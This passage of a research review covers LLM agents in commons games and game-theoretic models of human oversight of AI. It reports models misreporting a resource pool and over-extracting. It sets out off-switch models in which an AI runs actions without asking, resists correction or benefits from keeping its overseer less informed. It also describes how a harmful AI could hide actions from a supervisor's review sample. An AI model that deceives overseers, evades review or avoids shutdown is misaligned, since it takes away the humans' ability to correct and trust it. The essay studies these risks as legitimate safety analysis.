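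The averages also hide large differences between models. As king, GPT-4o kept the pool going in all five runs and took a large share only at the end. GPT-4o-mini, in the same role, took about 96% of what the others left, and the pool collapsed in the first round every time. Neither model's behavior changed when Borah replaced "king" and "peasant" with neutral names, so those words did not cause the collapse. A lack of understanding did not cause it either, since all six models chose the more profitable long-term strategy at least 92% of the time on a separate test.

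When kings could misreport the size of the pool, they did so in 108 of 115 rounds, and most understated it. This could have protected the resource by making the others take less, but the kings then took more.

The rules come from an experiment in which 19 people playing the king took an average of $18.16. In the first round, GPT-4o took $17.40 and GPT-4o-mini took $72.60. These figures are not a fair comparison of character, because the models knew that more rounds would follow and so had more reason to hold back than the people, who played only one.

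### Restraint without conversation

GovSim's agents can talk between seasons, but those in *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) cannot. Four households, all run by copies of one model, share an energy reserve that can hold 60 kWh and starts half full, the level at which it replenishes fastest. Each household's goal is to keep its own power on. It can store energy, add some to the reserve, switch off part of its demand or draw from the reserve at night. It sees how full the reserve is but not what the others did. The models were GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3. Each had ten runs in each of six conditions, for a total of 180 runs of 24 rounds.

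After using their own energy, the households needed 11 kWh a night from the reserve in the four main conditions. When the reserve could replace at least that much, all three models preserved it. In the scarcest condition, the reserve could replace only 9.2 kWh, and 29 of 30 runs at the basic reasoning setting emptied it. Cutting the households' nightly use of 40 kWh by only about 1.8 kWh would have made up the difference.

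A group that drew 11 kWh every night would empty the reserve in about ten rounds. The groups that emptied it took an average of 14 to 20 rounds, depending on the model, so they did draw less or contribute energy, but not enough. At least 93% of the shortages came in the second half of the game, when the reserve had almost stopped replenishing itself because little was left for it to grow from.

Selfishness alone doesn't explain this. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely self-interested households would preserve the reserve if they valued each round at 95% of the one before. At 90%, they would drain it roughly as the models did. The models may be impatient, but poor planning or a failure to anticipate the others could also produce this result. More reasoning greatly reduced the depletion for Gemini and made no clear difference for the other two models.

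Agents that cannot communicate have a further problem if they all reason the same way. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two agents that must pick up eight balls. If both reach for the same ball, neither gets it, and copies of one model tend to choose the same ball again after every collision. Asking each agent to predict its partner's choice is of limited help, because the partner is making the same prediction. Yuan and colleagues instead had each agent work out from the shared scene how the whole team should divide the task, then take the part that matched its public role. This gave the agents something close to a common rule. In GovSim without communication, the total gain was 400 with this method, compared with 207 with the prediction method.

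Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied much larger groups in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They had three models write complete strategies in advance and turn them into code. They collected 9,216 strategies, half from prompts asking for selfish play and half from prompts asking for play in the group's interest, and ran them in groups of 4 to 256. In their shared-resource game, heavy users earn twice as much per round as restrained ones. A full stock recovers to only 62.5% of capacity if half the players take heavily, and never recovers if all of them do. When simulated users copied whichever kind of strategy earned more, selfish strategies came to dominate larger groups, and total welfare in those groups was low.

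### Which restraints helped

The unequal versions of Borah's game give the most direct evidence for mutual limitation, because the pool survived less often whenever one agent was exempt from a limit that bound the others. Rehm's groups with a single lawmaker did slightly better than those that voted, which seems to point the other way, but the difference between 1 and 6 successes is small enough to be chance. Rehm's lawmaker could also only make laws, subject to an automatic check, while Borah's king could take the stock itself.

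Limits did not help when they left too little for everyone to live on. On Rehm's shrinking lake, voting protected each member from the others, but it also kept the group from taking the one step that would have matched demand to supply. The treasury helped because it gave the group more options it could agree on.

Knowing about a limit had much less effect than being held to one. The kings could see what remained in the pool, the households could see the reserve falling, and the TeamBench agents could see their command count. None of these experiments isolated the effect of the mutual monitoring and small early fines that Ostrom found in lasting commons. Rehm's laws could include penalties, but each group passed its own mixture of laws. Households in the energy study could never talk to each other, so the study can't show whether talking would have saved the reserve.

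The models' choices might also come from descriptions of famous games in their training data. Huynh and colleagues' basic prompt named the collective-risk dilemma. Removing the name and the moral language left average payments at low and high risk almost unchanged for four models, which suggests that this wording did not cause the choices. But the numbers stayed the same, and dividing 120 by six players and ten rounds gives the equal share. Familiarity is less likely to explain why the models drained the energy reserve, because its rules and story were new. A collective-risk game with unequal savings, or with a target that does not divide evenly, would test whether the models can do more than find the obvious share.

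## Teams of humans and AI systems

The pool in Borah's game usually collapsed when one agent had the final say. In a team of a person and an AI system, each may know something the other doesn't, so whichever one decides alone may lack some of the information. This applies even if the person has the final say, as many people would prefer.

### The off-switch game

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the off-switch game in 2017. In the game, an AI can carry out a proposed action, switch itself off, or wait while a human decides whether to let it go ahead. It aims to serve the human's preferences but is unsure what they are.

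Suppose the action is worth either +10 or −10 to the human, and the AI thinks there is a 70% chance it is worth +10. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 on average. If the AI waits, the human allows the action only when it is worth +10, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average. The AI has a reason to leave the off switch alone, because the human would use it only to prevent a loss.

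*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) covers the case where the human may also make mistakes. Let p be the AI's confidence that the action is good and r the chance that the human judges it correctly. Acting is worth 10(2p − 1) and waiting is worth 10(p + r − 1), so the AI does better to act alone exactly when p is greater than r. If the human is right 90% of the time, the AI should wait when it is 70% confident and act alone when it is 95% confident.

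The game also assumes that the human knows everything the AI knows. This is least likely to be true of the most capable systems, which may have more sensors than their supervisors and read far more.

### When each sees a different part

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) models a human and an AI that share one payoff but each see only part of the situation. The AI can always wait without loss if its observations add nothing to the human's, and it never needs to wait if the human's observations add nothing to its own. The better-informed party can decide alone without seeing everything, as long as it knows whatever the other could contribute, because then it makes no mistake that the other could have corrected.

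When a human and an AI each know something the other doesn't, giving either of them sole control can lead to bad outcomes. In one example, a human wants to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The AI has code for the job that works on only one version, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

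| | Legacy code (made for 1.0) | Modern code (made for 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits for approval, the human stops the code on version 1.0, where it would lose 1 on average, and allows it on version 2.0, where it gains 2 on average. She therefore stops legacy code on version 1.0, even though running it would have gained 3. Under the best joint policy, the AI avoids this mistake by running legacy code immediately and asking only about modern code.

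| Who decides | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| The AI alone, without asking | 1/2 |
| The human alone, with the AI always waiting | 1 |
| The AI runs legacy code and asks about modern code | 7/4 |
| Someone who sees both the version and the code | 2 |

In the model, an AI that runs code without asking the human is disabling its off switch. An AI that shares the human's goal can therefore have a reason to avoid shutdown, even when the human is perfectly rational.

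If the AI could tell the human which code it had, she could decide alone and they would reach 2. Garber and colleagues prove that this holds whenever one party can report everything it sees. The agreement protocols described earlier exchange estimates for a similar purpose. But partial communication can have the opposite effect. Garber and colleagues construct games in which an AI that always waits would almost never wait if it could send one additional message.

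Telling the human more can also make the AI ask less. A second version of the example has three equally likely operating systems and two equally likely types of code.

| | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose the human sees only the first digit of the version number. She allows all code on version 2.0 and stops it on versions 1.0 and 1.1, where running it would lose 0.75 on average. The AI should always wait for her decision, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the AI ran type A code without asking, it would gain 1 on version 1.0 but lose 2 on version 1.1.

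Now suppose she sees the full version number. She stops all code on 1.0 and allows it on 1.1 and 2.0. Type A code then runs on 1.1 whether or not the AI asks, so asking about it only prevents the gain of 1 on 1.0. The AI should run type A code immediately and ask only about type B. The average payoff rises to 4/3, compared with 7/6 if the AI still always asked.

The human gains from her extra information here, although she has a say in fewer cases. Garber and colleagues show that if she ignores what she could infer from the AI's decision to ask her, better information can lower the joint payoff, which gives the AI a reason to keep her less informed.

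### A question that works as a warning

In the file example, asking costs nothing. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, adds a cost and makes the human's preferences private as well. A warehouse robot is about to take an item from a top shelf with a fast, long-reach grasp. Its sensors show that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed, which the operator can't see from the floor. A grasp is worth +430 on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not. The operator puts the chance of a hazard at 0.30, so she expects the grasp to be worth

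0.70 × 430 − 0.30 × 840 = +49.

She would let the robot proceed unless she put the chance of a hazard above 430/1,270, or about 0.34. Asking her takes time worth 100. If a question wouldn't change her estimate, she would approve the grasp anyway, so the robot goes ahead without asking, although it knows that the stack will probably fall.

Suppose instead that both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. The question itself now tells the operator about the danger, and she stops the grasp. The robot doesn't know her priorities, and there is a 50% chance that she is a type of operator who would never want to stop it. Before anyone knows whether there is a hazard, the expected gain for the team is

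0.30 × (0.50 × 840 − 100) = 96.

In both cases the robot can ask the same question and the operator has the same power to stop the grasp if asked, so the gain comes entirely from what she infers from the question. The question replaces her own estimate of the danger, so that estimate no longer affects whether the robot should ask. Asking is worthwhile if the chance that she would want to stop a hazardous grasp is above 100/840, or about 12%.

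The warning loses its value if the robot asks too often. Each question about a safe grasp lowers the payoff by 100 and has a 50% chance of stopping that grasp, which is worth 430. The gain of 96 disappears once the robot asks about more than 44% of safe grasps. Above about 84%, the operator lets every grasp proceed because a question is such weak evidence of danger.

Tong shows that the team can also escape the failure through repetition. A hazardous grasp has a 90% chance of causing an accident and a safe one has none, so the operator will probably recognise the danger after the first accident. Or she may start to treat questions as warnings, but one round late. Either way, the first hazardous grasp goes ahead. That may be tolerable if it only spills goods, but if it could kill someone, the team has to agree on what a question means before the robot starts work.

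### When the AI may have other goals

So far, the human and the AI have shared one payoff. An AI with different goals might not ask the question because the human would say no. Even in the original off-switch game, the AI waits only because it is uncertain about its goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that an AI that treats its goal as settled learns nothing from a human's objection and has reason to regard it as interference. It also cites Ryan Carey's result that an AI with wrong assumptions about the human's values or rationality may resist correction even if it is uncertain.

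If the AI's goals are in doubt, letting the human make the final decision has a value that these models don't include. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the AI in the first file example has a harmful goal and will do damage worth 100 unless the human stops it, in which case the result is 0.

| Arrangement | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| The AI can run legacy code without asking | 0.99 × 1.75 − 0.01 × 100 = 0.73 |
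| The AI must always ask, and the human stops every harmful action | 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 |
| The AI must always ask, and the human stops half of them | 0.99 − 0.5 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.49 |

A 1% doubt is enough to reverse the earlier ranking and make mandatory approval worthwhile, but only if the human recognises and stops at least 74% of harmful actions. If the damage is 1,000 instead of 100, even a check that stops one harmful action in ten is better than none. But at that level of damage the average payoff is negative unless she stops more than 90%, so with a weaker check she would do better not to use the AI at all.

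Another approach is to build deference into the AI's goals. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) adapts the game of Garber and colleagues and gives the AI a small set of goals that guarantee it will accept correction. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), the goals have a strict order of priority, and the guarantee doesn't require the AI to be uncertain about the human's preferences. If such an AI always waited in the file example, the team would give up 0.75 per task when the AI was trustworthy. The proof applies to an AI that has these goals, so someone still has to make sure training produced them.

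### Supervisors who know too little or have too much to check

People who want AI systems to act more freely can reply that a badly informed supervisor also does harm. The human in the file example stops good code because she can't see what it is. *The Veto Variable* also cites work by Smitha Milli and colleagues, who found that when people aren't perfectly rational, an AI that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that follows their literal orders.

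Supervisors also have limited time. Suppose an AI proposes 200 actions a day and its supervisor can examine only 20. If she has to approve all 200, she approves 180 without examining them. *The Oversight Game* therefore studies when to use limited human attention. The AI could pick the 20 riskiest actions for her to examine. This would work well if the AI is honest, but an AI with a harmful goal would leave its harmful actions off the list. She could instead let it pick 15 and choose the other five at random from the remaining 185. If the AI hid one harmful action among those 185 each day, the random checks would take 37 days on average to find one. Random checks can therefore deter or expose repeated abuse, but they offer little protection against a single irreversible act.

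The information the supervisor sees matters as much as the number of cases she examines. In *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, Guo and Spiess (2026) ran a simulation with data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis. An algorithm chose which facts about each home to show a simulated decision-maker. Choosing up to ten facts separately for each home reduced losses by more than half compared with always showing the same ones. It also did better than showing all 43, because a true fact can make an estimate worse. For example, a large garden might lead to too high an estimate for a cheap house. Irrelevant reports similarly harmed the language-model teams in *TeamGym*.

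An algorithm's choice of which facts to show also conveys information, as the robot's question does. A sophisticated reader considers why the algorithm chose those facts, while a naive reader takes them at face value. Guo and Spiess prove that a selection designed for sophisticated readers can mislead naive ones by an arbitrarily large amount, and they recommend designing for naive readers. Their simulation had no human participants, so it doesn't show how real supervisors would read the facts.

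### Do teams beat their better member?

An AI can help a person do better even when the team does no better than the AI would alone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls improvement over the person alone *augmentation* and uses *synergy* only for teams that outperform both the person and the AI working alone. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues measured both effects in a 2024 review of 106 experiments, most of which used AI that did not generate text or images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the review for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), using almost entirely different studies. The table gives the average differences, measured in standard deviations.

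| | 2024 review | October 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the evidence | 370 comparisons | 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers |
| Team compared with the human alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Team compared with its better member | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If results follow a bell curve, an effect size of −0.35 puts the average team at about the 36th percentile of what its better member achieves alone. Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026) likewise write in *Addressing the Synergy Gap* that few studies find true synergy.

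The averages combine opposite results. In the 2024 data, teams beat their better member by 0.46 when the human was stronger and fell short by 0.54 when the AI was, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). The theory would predict this if the stronger AIs already had most of their human partners' information, because a person with control but nothing to add can only leave a good answer alone or make it worse. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 review found losses for teams making decisions and gains for teams creating content, and that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect.

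How a team organises its work may also matter. In the 2026 review, teams performed better, compared with their better member working alone, when the human and the AI handled different parts of the task. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 2024 data and found promising signs when people received both explanations from the AI and feedback on how their decisions turned out. Both findings come from comparing studies that also differed in other ways, so they are more useful as ideas for experiments than as advice.

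There are several reasons for caution about the main 2026 figure:

- Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons tested the AI alone, and results varied widely between experiments.
- AI agents found the papers and extracted the data. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, and the second AI that checked a larger sample could share the first one's errors.
- Picking the better member after seeing the results gives it an advantage when the two are close, because chance helps to decide which one looks better.

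The figure also measures only performance on the task. It does not count any protection that giving humans the final say provides against an AI with different goals. A hospital could therefore let doctors overrule a diagnostic system even if this makes its answers slightly worse on average, if it has reason to fear rare failures that the experiments did not include.

*What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) reviewed 54 experiments published before April 2025. In the largest group, 18 experiments, an AI advised one person, and only that person could make the final decision. People also led some of the other teams, so they led in more than a third of the experiments. Humans managed others in 20 experiments and AI in 2, while AI gave advice in 32 and humans in 4. No experiment deliberately gave the human and the AI opposing aims. Researchers have therefore often tested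 human control, but not where the main argument for it applies, which is when the AI's goals differ from the human's.

### Two instructions over Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane collided at night over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both planes had TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that tells one crew to climb and the other to descend when two aircraft get too close. The official account is *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency.

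The Zurich controller responsible for both planes noticed the danger too late and told the Tupolev to descend. The Tupolev's TCAS then issued an instruction to climb. One crew member pointed this out, but another replied that the controller was guiding them down, and they continued to descend. The Boeing's TCAS issued an instruction to descend at 21:34:56, and its crew began to follow it about two seconds later. Both planes were descending when they collided at 21:35:32.

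The controller could follow all the traffic in his area, but he didn't know what instructions TCAS had given the crews. The Boeing's crew reported their descent to him 13 seconds before the collision. TCAS had coordinated its instructions to the two planes but had no access to his. The danger arose because one crew followed TCAS while the other followed the controller. If both had followed TCAS, one plane would have climbed and the other descended.

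The controller was also an overloaded supervisor. The BFU found that the Swiss air navigation company had for years tolerated one controller working alone on quiet nights while the other rested.

The crews had no clear rule for such a conflict. The BFU found the international regulations on TCAS incomplete and partly contradictory, and FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that national regulators and manufacturers had interpreted them differently. Yet the design of TCAS allowed crews only to follow its instructions. The BFU, quoted by FlightGlobal, says this could mean departing from a controller's instructions on vertical separation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets the global rules, now agrees that crews should follow TCAS over the controller, according to the pilots' website Code7700's *Case Study DHL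 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*.

The clarified TCAS rule gives a machine priority over a human controller, but only for one kind of manoeuvre during a few seconds of danger. People chose the rule in advance, and it works only if every crew knows it and expects the others to follow it. It suits TCAS because nobody doubts the system's goal and there is no time to check its advice. A general-purpose AI may also act too fast for anyone to check, but speed alone is a poor reason to give it priority over people if its goals are uncertain.
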